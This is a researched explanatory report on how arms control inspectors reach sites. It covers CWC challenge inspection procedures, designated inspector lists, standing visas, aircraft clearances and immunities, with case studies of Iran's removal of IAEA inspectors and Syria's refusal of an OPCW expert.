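# Inspector transit logistics: points of entry, visas and aircraft clearances

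## The steps between a demand for inspection and arrival at the site

Many arms control treaties let each party check on the others through on-site inspections, in which foreign officials visit places such as factories, missile bases and laboratories. Most inspections are routine visits to sites that the host state has declared. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, usually at another state's request. The host state has agreed in advance not to refuse it. Some proposals for international agreements on AI include similar inspections, though no inspectors exist yet for such agreements.

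The best-known demand for inspection is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any member may demand an inspection of any facility on another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared it. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop at which 28 experts discussed such an inspection stage by stage. He calls the power a "safety net" because it exists to find, and so to deter, whatever states leave out of the declarations that routine inspections cover.

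The *requesting state* asks for the inspection, and the *inspected state* is the one whose territory or facility the team will visit. The *inspectorate* employs and sends the inspectors. For the CWC, it is the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Sometimes there is also a *host state*, whose territory contains another state's facility. Tucker notes that Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base at Guantánamo Bay. A state is responsible for places under its control, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* includes military bases abroad among them. In an inspection at Guantánamo, the United States would therefore be the inspected state and Cuba the host state.

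The value of a challenge inspection depends on how quickly inspectors arrive. A violator who learns that they are on the way can truck munitions out, clean the reactors and send the staff home. Traces can linger in soil and effluent, which the CWC lets inspectors sample from a strip outside the fence, but inspectors can't sample drums that have already been removed.

The rules for challenge inspections have to work even when a government opposes the visit, but speed matters much less when it wants the team to come. In 2025 the OPCW and the Syrian authorities agreed to postpone a visit to a military base because nobody could guarantee the team's security (OPCW, 2026). The Secretariat advised the Syrians to safeguard the undeclared items in place. It received the information it needed for a safe deployment on 4 January 2026, and the team reached the base on 27 January. The delay was tolerable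 because Syria's new government had replaced Bashar al-Assad's and had its own reasons to expose his weapons programme.

### What a state controls

A state that has promised not to refuse an inspection still controls its borders, airspace and customs. It decides which foreigners may enter and with what documents, and an aircraft other than a regular airliner generally needs its permission to fly in. Its customs officers may open, hold or turn back whatever a team brings. A government can therefore keep inspectors out without openly breaking its promise, by taking ten days to issue a visa or holding a spectrometer in customs, because either delay looks like ordinary bureaucracy.

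Treaties with short-notice inspections try to get the state's consent to each of these steps before any inspection is planned. To get inspectors across the border, they provide for the *designated inspector*, a named person whom the state has accepted in advance, and the *standing visa*, a multiple-entry visa that the state issues in advance and that stays valid for a year or more. They also fix the *point of entry*, an airport or other place that the state has named in advance and through which teams must arrive.

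Airspace is a problem mainly for *non-scheduled aircraft*, which are owned or chartered for the trip rather than run as a regular airline service. To avoid this, a state issues a *standing diplomatic clearance number* in advance, which gives inspection aircraft permission to enter its airspace. For customs, the parties agree on a list of *approved equipment* that inspectors may bring in and the inspected state may check. A treaty can also allow *pre-positioned equipment*, which is stored at a point of entry or elsewhere in the region until a team needs it.

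### From request to site

A fictional case that Thomas Cataldo of the US Department of Defense wrote for Tucker's workshop illustrates the steps. The United States suspects that a chemical complex in an invented country, D.I.R.E., is making nerve agents. At 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July 2002, it hands an inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General. Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the legal rules for the process. The request must name the inspected state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the concern about non-compliance, and an observer from the requesting state. The requesting state can provide the site's location later.

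The next step is the decision to send a team. Under the CWC, the Director-General must dispatch inspectors as soon as possible unless the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, blocks the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. A member that is absent or has no instructions from its capital therefore counts in favour of the inspection. Tucker's participants thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely. Treaties between two states have no such step, since the inspecting side decides for itself.

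Notification is the formal message to the inspected state. In the scenario, the United States gives the Director-General the name of the site at 3:45 a.m. on 2 July, and he notifies D.I.R.E. 15 minutes later. The notification form has spaces for each inspector's name and passport number, and lists the flights. It includes warnings about lithium batteries, radioactive isotopes in the test instruments and controlled drugs in the medical kits. The aircraft clearance line reads "N/A" because the team is flying on commercial airlines. D.I.R.E.'s border, aviation and customs officials can all work from this one message.

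The call-up of the team has been going on since the previous morning. The Director-General picks inspectors from a list of those designated for challenge inspections, leaving out nationals of the requesting and inspected states. Some of those listed are away on routine inspections, and the inspected state may have excluded others in advance. The rest may need visas, which Secretariat staff apply for while the inspectors are briefed on the country's politics, weather and health risks.

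The team then has to fly, but the Secretariat has no aircraft of its own. According to Tucker's participants, negotiators discussed buying some but judged the cost excessive, and the Secretariat found chartering from the UN World Food Program too expensive. A charter would also need crew visas and clearance from the countries along its route. The scenario's 30 inspectors therefore depend on airline seats, and each of the two airlines that serve D.I.R.E. has only ten available per flight. Four people go ahead as an advance team on 2 July, and the other 26 follow on three flights the next day.

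The advance team lands at 5:00 p.m., forty minutes late, and officials at the point of entry tell its members that this is their official arrival time. The team leader hands over the inspection mandate and the requested perimeter, a line on a map around the area that the requesting state wants inspected, and the two sides start negotiating over the perimeter. About 6,000 kilograms of equipment arrives a day later, and D.I.R.E. examines it before anyone may leave. Participants estimate that such a check takes four to six hours if the inspected state insists on looking at every item. The inspected state then drives the team about 150 miles by bus to the site, and the inspectors reach the edge of the complex at 2:00 a.m. on 4 July.

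Many of these steps can overlap. The Secretariat assembles the team while the Council deliberates, and Part X lets the team set out before the deadline for settling the perimeter. Other steps must wait, since the notification cannot be sent until the site is named, the team cannot board without visas, and the equipment cannot be checked until the freight arrives. In the scenario, waiting for airline seats causes the longest delay. By 10:00 a.m. on 3 July the two sides disagree about only one riverbank on the perimeter, but D.I.R.E. keeps the advance team at the point of entry until 9:00 that evening, when the last inspector has landed and its officials have finished checking the equipment. D.I.R.E. is entitled to do this, but a state that wished to look cooperative could have sent the advance team to watch the gates on the first night. Arrival times can therefore differ considerably under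 the same rules.

### Two clocks

The *notice period* is the time between notifying the inspected state and the team's arrival at the point of entry. The *site warning time* is the time between the state learning which site will be inspected and the team's arrival there. In the scenario, the state receives notification at 4:00 a.m. on 2 July and the team reaches the point of entry at 5:00 p.m. that day, so the notice period is 13 hours. The same message identifies the site, which the team reaches at 2:00 a.m. on 4 July, so the site warning time is 46 hours.

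Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the notice period and the site's warning time start together because the notification must include the site's location. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming but named the base only after the team had landed. The notice period therefore ended before the site's warning time began, and a state with dozens of bases could not get them all ready in the meantime.

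Withholding the site's name helps less against a violator with a single secret plant. As Tucker's participants pointed out, such a state knows where the violation is and can start cleaning up as soon as it hears of any request. It may well hear early, because the request goes to every Council member and the Secretariat cannot keep it secret. In the scenario, a friendly delegate could have tipped off D.I.R.E. some twenty hours before the official notification. The formal timelines therefore give only the minimum warning a state will have.

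Under the CWC, inspectors may not enter the site until days after they reach the perimeter. Once there, they can immediately watch the gates and, within limits, inspect departing vehicles. For part of the time before they arrive, Part X requires the inspected state to record vehicles leaving the site. This log is weak evidence because the inspected state keeps it, though gaps in it might be informative.

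### The treaties and where they stand

The CWC is in force almost everywhere, but no state has publicly requested a challenge inspection under it. Tucker found that no member requested one in the first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and could have done so. The workshop's discussion suggests that the reasons are political. The treaty sets no standard of evidence, and many governments would take a request made without consulting them privately first as a "slap in the face". *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes after the chemical attack on Douma.

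The OPCW had the government's help when it found undeclared munitions in Syria in May 2026. UN News' *Syria* reports that the new authorities opened sites and handed over documents. By October, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs there, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Only exercises have tested the travel rules for challenge inspections. The exercises that several states had held by 2002 used teams of roughly ten people, a third of the number in Cataldo's scenario.

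The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and opened each country's missile sites to the other's inspectors. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. START I, signed in 1991, reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals and was in force until 2009. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, START I's verification measures were the starting point for New START's.

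The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), open for signature since 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspection after a suspicious event. It has not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Nobody can yet request an inspection under the treaty, though its preparatory organisation in Vienna runs practice inspections.

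The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, has safeguards agreements in force with most of the world's states. Under these agreements, it inspects nuclear material and facilities to check that nothing goes into weapons. It can also request special inspections beyond the routine ones, but rarely does. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused.

After the 1991 Gulf War, two UN commissions searched Iraq for banned weapons. UNSCOM lasted until 1999, and the Security Council closed its successor, UNMOVIC, in 2007. Their powers came from Security Council resolutions passed after Iraq's military defeat, so they could claim freedoms of travel that few states would grant in a treaty.

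New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. Inspectors went to bases that the other side had declared, so these were not strictly challenge inspections, but they came at short notice and needed the same travel arrangements. The pandemic halted them in 2020, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). NTI reports that Russia formally suspended them in August 2022, saying that American travel restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine deprived it of its right to inspect on American territory. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty in February 2023.

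When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years. *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Putin had supported an extension but Trump declined, calling the treaty "badly negotiated". Six months later, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had shown no interest in Moscow's offer to maintain the key provisions temporarily, and that the two governments were not discussing it.

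Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has far fewer warheads and so less reason to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. They announced no plans for arms-control talks.

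## Lists of inspectors approved in advance

Governments want to know who is coming, partly because an inspector could also be a spy, so inspection treaties let them review the names and refuse some. This vetting could take weeks if it began only after someone had demanded an inspection. Designating inspectors in advance lets states vet them before anyone has a particular site in mind. How well this works depends on how freely, and how late, a state may refuse inspectors.

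### Designation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* reproduces, sets out how states approve inspectors in advance. Within 30 days of the convention's entry into force, the Technical Secretariat had to send every member the names, nationalities and ranks of the people it proposed as inspectors and inspection assistants, with a description of their qualifications and experience. Each state had to acknowledge the list immediately. It then had 30 days to accept or refuse each person in writing, and anyone it had not refused by then counted as designated. The same procedure applies whenever the Secretariat adds or replaces someone.

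A state that raises no objection within 30 days accepts every inspector on the list, even if its ministry lost the file or its government was stalling to avoid an open refusal. The 30 days start only when the state acknowledges the list. It must do so "immediately", but the rule sets no fixed deadline, so a state could delay the start by acknowledging late. When the Secretariat announces an inspection, by contrast, the state has one hour to acknowledge the message.

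A state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. The Secretariat then cannot send that person to places under the state's jurisdiction or control, but can still send them elsewhere. If one member's facility is on another member's territory, both states must have accepted the inspectors. At Guantánamo Bay, for example, the United States and Cuba would each have to accept every member of a team.

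A state may also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector, again without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. This delay makes an early leak of a challenge request less useful, because a government that learned of the request a few days ahead could not exclude the best munitions expert in time.

Under paragraph 5, once the Director-General has notified a state of an inspection, that state may not seek the removal of anyone named on the team list. This rule does more for speed than any of the others. A formal objection lodged after notification would take 30 days to take effect, and the team should have gone home by then, but the rule also bars informal requests. A government may not ask the Director-General to replace one inspector as a courtesy, and its officials may not hint at the airport that the rest of the team would get through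 faster without that person.

If a state could object to an inspector after notification, the Director-General would have to argue or find a substitute, and either would delay the inspection. A substitute would have to come from the same list, be free that day and hold a visa. If flights were as full as those in Cataldo's scenario, the substitute might also have to wait a day for a seat. The state could then object to the substitute. Refusals made months earlier create some paperwork for the Secretariat, while a dispute after notification gives a violator more time to clean up.

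The text does not settle what happens when a state objects to an inspector 20 days before it receives notice of an inspection, so that the objection takes effect ten days after the notice. Paragraph 5 does not plainly cover this case, because the state did not seek the removal after being notified. But the right to object is "subject to" paragraph 5, which suggests that the inspector may stay. The Secretariat can avoid the question by leaving that person off the team.

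These rules don't limit how many people a state may refuse, but Part II requires it to accept enough to allow for availability and rotation. If the Director-General thinks refusals are getting in the way of the Secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council. Part II does not set a deadline for the Council or specify what it should do.

### The separate list for challenge inspections

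Inspectors on the general list can carry out challenge inspections only if they are also on a second list. Under Part X of the annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Director-General draws up this list from the routine inspectors. He must include enough people with the right skills to leave him some choice and give due regard to drawing them from as many parts of the world as possible. Inspectors are designated by the same procedure for both lists, so a state can accept someone for routine inspections and refuse the same person for challenge inspections. A government with something to hide could therefore shrink the challenge list without disrupting the more visible routine inspections.

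Part X does not say why nationals of the requesting and inspected states are kept off the team, but the reasons are fairly clear. A team that included the requesting state's citizens would look like that state's own team, and the inspected state's citizens would be investigating a government that has power over them and their families. The rule can also leave the team with less expertise. If the United States requested an inspection in Russia, the team would lose its American and Russian members, and those two countries once had the world's largest chemical arsenals and have many of the people who know such weapons first-hand. Inspectors from allied countries, such as Britain or Poland, could still go unless Russia had refused them in advance.

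Part X lets a state check that enough people are available before it requests an inspection, by asking the Director-General whether the Secretariat could act immediately. If he can't confirm this at once, he must do so as early as he can and tell the state when the Secretariat is likely to be ready. If he concludes that the Secretariat can no longer respond in time, he may ask the Executive Council to improve the situation.

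### New START's list of 300

Under New START, all inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting side, whereas the CWC bars citizens of the country requesting a challenge inspection from the inspection team. Each side could list up to 300 inspectors. The two governments had to exchange their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force and issue visas within another 30 days, which allowed inspections to start on day 60.

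After that, a side could amend its list at most once every 45 days, adding no more than 30 inspectors each time. Replacing all 300 would have taken ten amendments, with at least 405 days between the first and the last. The limits also kept the receiving side from having to vet many new names at once.

The inspected side could object to a proposed inspector only in four cases:

- the person was under indictment for a crime on its territory;
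- a court had convicted the person in a criminal prosecution;
- it had previously expelled the person;
- it had already had the person struck off for breaking the rules on inspections.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* extended these grounds to inspectors whom the other side had already accepted. If the inspected side established that one of the grounds applied to an inspector, the inspecting side had to remove that person from its list and promptly recall them, even during a visit. The CWC forbids such removals once a team is on its way. They carried less risk under New START because they required a fact about the person's record, whereas the CWC requires no reason.

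The crews of inspection aircraft had no such protection, and either side could reject a crew member simply by finding that person unacceptable. This did little harm, since one qualified pilot can replace another and the crew stayed at the point of entry while the inspectors went to the base.

### Open and closed grounds for refusal

The CWC lets a state refuse an inspector on any grounds, while New START allowed refusal only on specified grounds. The broader right has a legitimate use, because a security service may know that an inspector works for foreign intelligence but be unable to prove it without exposing its source. It probably also makes states readier to admit inspectors of many nationalities whom they had no part in choosing. New START had less need for this right, since each side knew that the inspectors worked for the rival government and relied on escorts to control where they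 went.

Letting a state refuse inspectors on any grounds also makes abuse easy, because each refusal is lawful on its own. The state can remove the most experienced inspectors one at a time, or everyone from a country that has displeased it. The inspectorate then has to argue that the refusals taken together are unlawful, and whether the number of inspectors left is "sufficient" is a matter of opinion.

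A closed list of grounds for rejecting inspectors can also be abused, though with more effort. A government can expel people and may be able to get its prosecutors to indict them. A former embassy officer whom Moscow had once expelled in a diplomatic quarrel could not have served as an inspector in Russia. But a false indictment has to name a person and a crime, and it leaves a record. The other side could also have retaliated in kind against the next Russian team. The OPCW cannot retaliate this way because it has no territory to keep a state's inspectors out of.

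A treaty could also let a state refuse inspectors without giving reasons, but only up to a fixed number each year. Neither the CWC nor New START did this. Limiting the grounds for refusing inspectors doesn't help when something else keeps them out, as in 2022, when Russia suspended New START inspections over travel restrictions.

### How many names a list needs

How large a list must be to keep one team ready at all times depends on a few quantities that can be put into figures. The figures here are illustrative, apart from the size of the team:

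- The team has 30 members, as in Cataldo's scenario, and all of them must be able to leave within a day.
- Each inspector spends 20 weeks a year on standby at headquarters. Routine inspections take up another 20 weeks, leave takes 6, and training and sickness take the remaining 6.
- For any given inspection, the inspected state's refusals and the bar on nationals together exclude one person in five.

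Keeping 30 inspectors on standby for 52 weeks takes 1,560 inspector-weeks. If each person covers 20 weeks, that requires 78 people. If one in five drops out, the list needs 98 names to leave 78 (78 ÷ 0.8 = 97.5).

| Change to one assumption | Names needed |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| A team of 10, the rough size in the exercises held by 2002 | 33 |
| 10 weeks of standby a year instead of 20 | 195 |
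| Half the list excluded instead of a fifth | 156 |

These totals wrongly treat all inspectors as interchangeable. Suppose that two of the 30 places must go to physicians. Keeping both filled takes 104 weeks of standby a year, so the list needs six physicians. If the inspected state refuses two of the 98 inspectors on the list and both are physicians, the other four physicians can cover only 80 weeks, and the team has one physician instead of two for 24 weeks of the year. To keep both places filled after two such refusals, the list would need eight physicians, or other inspectors with medical training.

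Under New START, the annex required at least two members of every team to speak the inspected side's language. The limit of 300 names was still generous, since the 18 inspections allowed each year would have filled only 180 places with teams of ten. The inspecting side also chose its own dates, so it did not need a team permanently on call.

### Iran's removal of IAEA inspectors

Iran has shown how much damage a state can do by refusing specialists. The IAEA inspects Iran's nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, that allows Iran to object to inspectors it has already accepted. In its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (4 September 2023), the agency complained that Iran had removed experienced inspectors and denied visas to officials. On 16 September, Iran withdrew the designations of several more inspectors.

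Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, responded the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023). He said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had worked at Iran's enrichment plants, where centrifuges concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use.

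The agency did not publish a headcount. According to a Vienna-based diplomat quoted in Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, which already had no American or British members. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, later spoke of inspectors from three European countries. In both accounts Iran selected the inspectors by nationality, but the number of countries differs.

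Iran's foreign ministry called the decision retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Eslami complained of the three European countries' "harsh political behaviors" and argued that Iran was within its rights. Grossi agreed only that Iran had the right to object.

Grossi objected to how Iran had used that right, and the IAEA set out his case in a second report under the same title on 15 November. He argued that Iran was punishing inspectors for their governments' statements, which made the agency's technical work depend on politics. On 31 October he had also written to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, citing the relevant article of the safeguards agreement, and asked him to reconsider. Eslami replied that the claim "is not compelling and lacks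 any legal basis", but added that he was exploring ways to meet the request. A week later, Grossi was still calling the removals a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

The weak point in Grossi's legal case was that inspections continued. His letter warned of a risk to them but did not claim that any had been lost. The harm was to their quality, which is harder to prove because nobody can list what newcomers have missed. An inspector who has spent years in an enrichment plant may notice a change in the pipework that a newcomer would not.

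The CWC's rules would not have prevented the removals either, but they would have delayed them by 30 days and let the Director-General take the matter to the Executive Council. New START's rules would have blocked the removals, since an inspector's nationality was not a ground for refusal.

By late 2026 the IAEA had far less access to Iran, but the removal of inspectors from the approved list explains little of the loss. Some of the loss began before the removals, since the agency has been unable to see data from its cameras in centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal.

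The largest loss of access came during the June 2025 war, when Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law the following month. No IAEA inspectors, whatever their nationality or experience, have had access to the key sites since then, and restoring every designation would not have reopened the enrichment plants.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. After an interim peace accord in June, Grossi said Iran would have to admit inspectors to comply, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to do so (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

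The effects of the war are harder to separate from those of the suspension. According to an AFP report carried by Arab News in November, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", but blamed a lack of cooperation for its inability to rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The visit to Bushehr also suggests that cooperation is the problem, because it shows that Iran can admit inspectors when it chooses to. Bombed sites may well be dangerous to enter, but that does not explain why Iran has not told the agency where its enriched uranium is.

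Iran's 2023 removal of inspectors from its approved list will matter more if the plants reopen. According to Reuters, Grossi said the first task would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors would have to account for that stockpile in damaged plants. The inspectors Iran removed are among those best able to compare the plants with their earlier state. If Iran still refuses them, others will have to make the comparison from their notes.

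## Standing visas and legal immunities for inspectors

An inspector whom a state has accepted may still need a visa to enter it. The European Union's Visa Code gives the consulates of Schengen countries 15 calendar days to decide on a short-stay application, including one for a business trip, or up to 45 days if a case needs more scrutiny. Under British guidance, people who apply from abroad for a visitor visa, which covers business trips, can expect a decision in about three weeks. The United States sets no general deadline. Most applicants for a business visa need an interview first, and the wait for one varies between consulates and can last months.

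Standing visas avoid the delay and loss of secrecy that can result from applying after an inspection is requested. In Cataldo's scenario, the advance team arrived 13 hours after the notification, while Schengen countries normally have up to 15 days to decide on a visa application. Consular staff who receive 30 applications from the OPCW in one morning can also guess the reason.

### The visa rules in three treaties

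The CWC and New START both required states to issue standing visas. The same requirement appears in the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, the template for agreements that give the agency wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

| Treaty | Time allowed for issuing the visa | Minimum validity | What the visa covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list of inspectors | Two years | Multiple entry and exit, and transit |
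| New START | 30 days after the state receives the list | 24 months | Entry and stay for inspections only |
| IAEA Model Additional Protocol | One month after the agency's request | One year, renewed as long as the designation lasts | Multiple entry and exit, and transit |

Under the CWC, the 30-day periods for refusing an inspector and for issuing the visa run concurrently. If a ministry does nothing, the inspector becomes designated anyway but has no visa, and the convention has no rule that treats an overdue visa as granted. It is unclear whether the Director-General could refer a missing visa to the Executive Council, as he can with refusals.

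Part II of the Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires a state that has been told of a team's arrival to ensure the team can enter immediately. A state could do this by issuing missing visas at the airport. However, inspectors on commercial flights must first get past check-in, and airlines often turn away passengers without visas because many countries fine airlines that carry them.

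New START took its 24-month minimum for visa validity from START I. START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (United States Department of State) also made the inspecting side responsible for ensuring that its people used the visas only for inspections and monitoring. This limit was useful between rivals because an intelligence officer could otherwise make good use of a two-year visa. A government can also cancel a valid visa, as the United States did with those of Russia's New START inspectors in 2023.

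### Renewals, transit and UN travel documents

Of the three texts, only the IAEA's expressly requires states to renew visas. The CWC obliges a state to provide visas after it receives the list of inspectors or changes to that list, but it does not address a visa that expires after two years when the inspector's entry has not changed. The duty presumably continues, because the visas are meant to let every designated inspector in, but a reluctant state could let them expire and wait for a reminder.

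Renewing visas is also a lot of work. If 100 of the CWC's members require a visa from a particular inspector and each visa lasts two years, the inspector needs 50 renewals a year. If each embassy keeps the passport for five working days, the passport spends 250 days a year in embassies, which is practically the whole working year. Longer visas and electronic ones would reduce the problem. The Secretariat had evidently not solved it by 2002, when Tucker's participants still expected some inspectors to need visas after a request.

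IAEA staff can carry a United Nations travel document, the *laissez-passer*, and so can OPCW staff where states recognise it. They can travel on it while their national passport is at an embassy. It does not replace a visa, though some states waive the visa requirement for holders. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations obliges states to accept the document and to handle its holders' visa applications "as speedily as possible", but sets no deadline.

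Teams on commercial flights often have to change planes, so they may need visas for countries they are not inspecting. The CWC's visa rule mentions transit visas but describes their purpose as letting inspectors enter "that State Party" to carry out inspections. A state could argue that the rule doesn't cover a team passing through, since it has no inspection to carry out there, but this argument is weak because it would give the word "transit" almost no effect. Countries outside the convention are not obliged by it to issue visas to inspectors. Egypt has never joined, so an inspector changing planes in Cairo depends on Egypt's goodwill.

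### What immunity protects

Part II gives inspectors protections borrowed from those diplomats have under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. Inspectors have personal *inviolability*, which means the state may not arrest or detain them and must take reasonable steps to protect them from attack. They are immune from prosecution and from most civil lawsuits, nobody can compel them to testify, and their notes are protected from copying. The protection lasts from arrival to departure. For acts done on duty it continues afterwards, so a state cannot prosecute an inspector for what she did during the inspection if she later returns on holiday.

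The team's papers, correspondence, living quarters and offices are also inviolable. The team may communicate with the Secretariat in code, so it can report a suspicion without alerting its hosts. Samples and approved equipment have similar protection, subject to the convention's rules on checking them, and the state may not charge customs duties on them.

The Vienna Convention generally exempts a diplomat's personal baggage from inspection, but Part II does not give inspectors this exemption. A customs officer may therefore have grounds to open an inspector's suitcase, though not to read the papers in it. Inspectors may bring in personal belongings free of duty, except for goods that the law bans or quarantine rules control.

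The observer sent by the requesting state has the same immunities as the inspectors, except the protection for samples and equipment. The provision in Part II that requires states to issue standing visas does not mention observers.

Inspectors passing through other member states have the protection that the Vienna Convention gives diplomats in transit. They may not be arrested, and their papers, samples and approved equipment keep the protection they have in the inspected state. But the Convention protects a diplomat in transit only if the transit state has issued any visa it requires, so an inspector who lands without a required transit visa may lack immunity as well as permission to enter.

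### Abuse and waiver

Part II requires inspectors to respect local law despite their immunity and, as far as their mandate allows, to stay out of the country's internal affairs. If the state believes that an inspector has abused her immunity, for example by photographing an unrelated air base or running over a pedestrian, it must consult the Director-General to establish whether she has and, if so, how to prevent a repetition.

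This remedy is weaker than the one governments have against diplomats, whom they can expel at any time without giving a reason. An inspected state with the same power could end an inspection by expelling the team leader. The state may still object to the inspector's designation, but the objection comes too late to affect the inspection under way.

The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from the courts if he believes that the immunity would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the convention's implementation. The waiver must be express, so nobody can infer it from his silence or from an inspector's willingness to talk to the police. Under the text, he "may" waive immunity when both conditions hold, but need not.

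START I set the same conditions for waiving immunity but left the decision to the inspecting side. A government would rarely hand one of its own officials to a rival's courts. The Director-General has somewhat more reason to agree, because he answers to all the members, including the one whose citizen was hurt. He also has to consider whether a government has invented the charge to punish an inspector for what she found.

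### Syria's refusal of one expert

The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team had been working since 2014 to resolve gaps in the chemical weapons declaration that Syria had to make on joining the CWC in 2013, and held rounds of consultations with Syrian officials in Damascus. From 30 April 2021, the Secretariat tried to arrange the 25th round, proposing 18 May to 1 June. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), Syria first replied on 16 August and agreed to dates in October.

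On 3 September, Syria told the OPCW Secretariat that it had not approved visas for every member of the team, and it then confirmed that it was refusing one person. The Secretariat asked it to reconsider, but Syria repeated the refusal on 23 September. The OPCW replied the same day that the expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years and that Syria had no right to choose the Secretariat's experts. It would not send the team without that person.

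The OPCW proposed a shorter meeting in The Hague instead. Syria accepted but asked the organisation to pay for its delegation's travel and accommodation. The Secretariat replied that Syria could avoid these costs by issuing all the visas, according to the OPCW's next monthly report under the same title (2021). Syria later complained that the meeting had been blocked for "very unconvincing reasons".

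The person refused was the team's lead technical expert, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete, Delegates Tell Security Council*. By mid-2022 Syria was also demanding that the expert be excluded from a smaller round of talks in Beirut, where no Syrian visa was needed. This suggests that Syria objected to the person rather than to the visa. The two sides agreed to exchange letters in the meantime, though Syria's foreign minister accepted that letters could not replace consultations.

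Syria's representative told the Security Council that the expert it had refused a visa had not been objective and could easily be replaced, according to the United Nations. Syria also said it had a sovereign right to decide whether to issue visas to international officials. The Syrian Arab Republic (2022) pointed out that it had given visas to the rest of the Secretariat's staff and claimed a right to ask for the replacement of one expert.

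The CWC's open right to refuse inspectors would have given Syria a good case in an ordinary inspection, but Security Council resolution 2118, adopted in September 2013, imposed stricter duties. Paragraph 7 required Syria to accept personnel designated by the OPCW and give them immediate and unfettered access. Syria argued that the paragraph did not apply to the Declaration Assessment Team, which it described as helping with its declaration rather than investigating. The paragraph makes no such distinction, so the OPCW had the stronger legal argument.

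It is less clear whether the OPCW was wise to keep the whole team at home. Milad Atieh (2022), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said that Syria would have admitted everyone if the Director-General had replaced one person, and asked whether the Secretariat had no other experts. Sending a substitute would have restarted the talks. But it would also have let Syria remove the person with perhaps the best knowledge of its earlier answers, and other governments could have made the same demand. Iran's removal of experienced IAEA inspectors shows why that knowledge matters.

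The OPCW eventually sent a reduced team for limited visits in January and April 2023, while the full round remained blocked, according to the United Nations. The 25th round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years. A UN official told the Security Council that all the "required" experts had gone, which leaves open whether the refused expert was among them. Almost 26 months had passed since Syria first reported the visa problem.

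Syria also held up the OPCW's work by not answering visa requests. A single officer ran the OPCW's command post in Damascus. In July and August 2021, the OPCW's Secretariat asked three times for a visa for the next officer and received no reply. The outgoing officer left on 11 August, and the post had only support staff from a UN body until 1 September. It had already been without an OPCW officer earlier that year. The OPCW reported that these delays had affected the planning of several other missions.

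In 2019, Syria refused visas to the entire team that the OPCW's member states had created to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Syria did not recognise the decision that set up the team, according to a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Members of the team first visited Damascus with the Director-General in February 2025, two months after Assad's fall.

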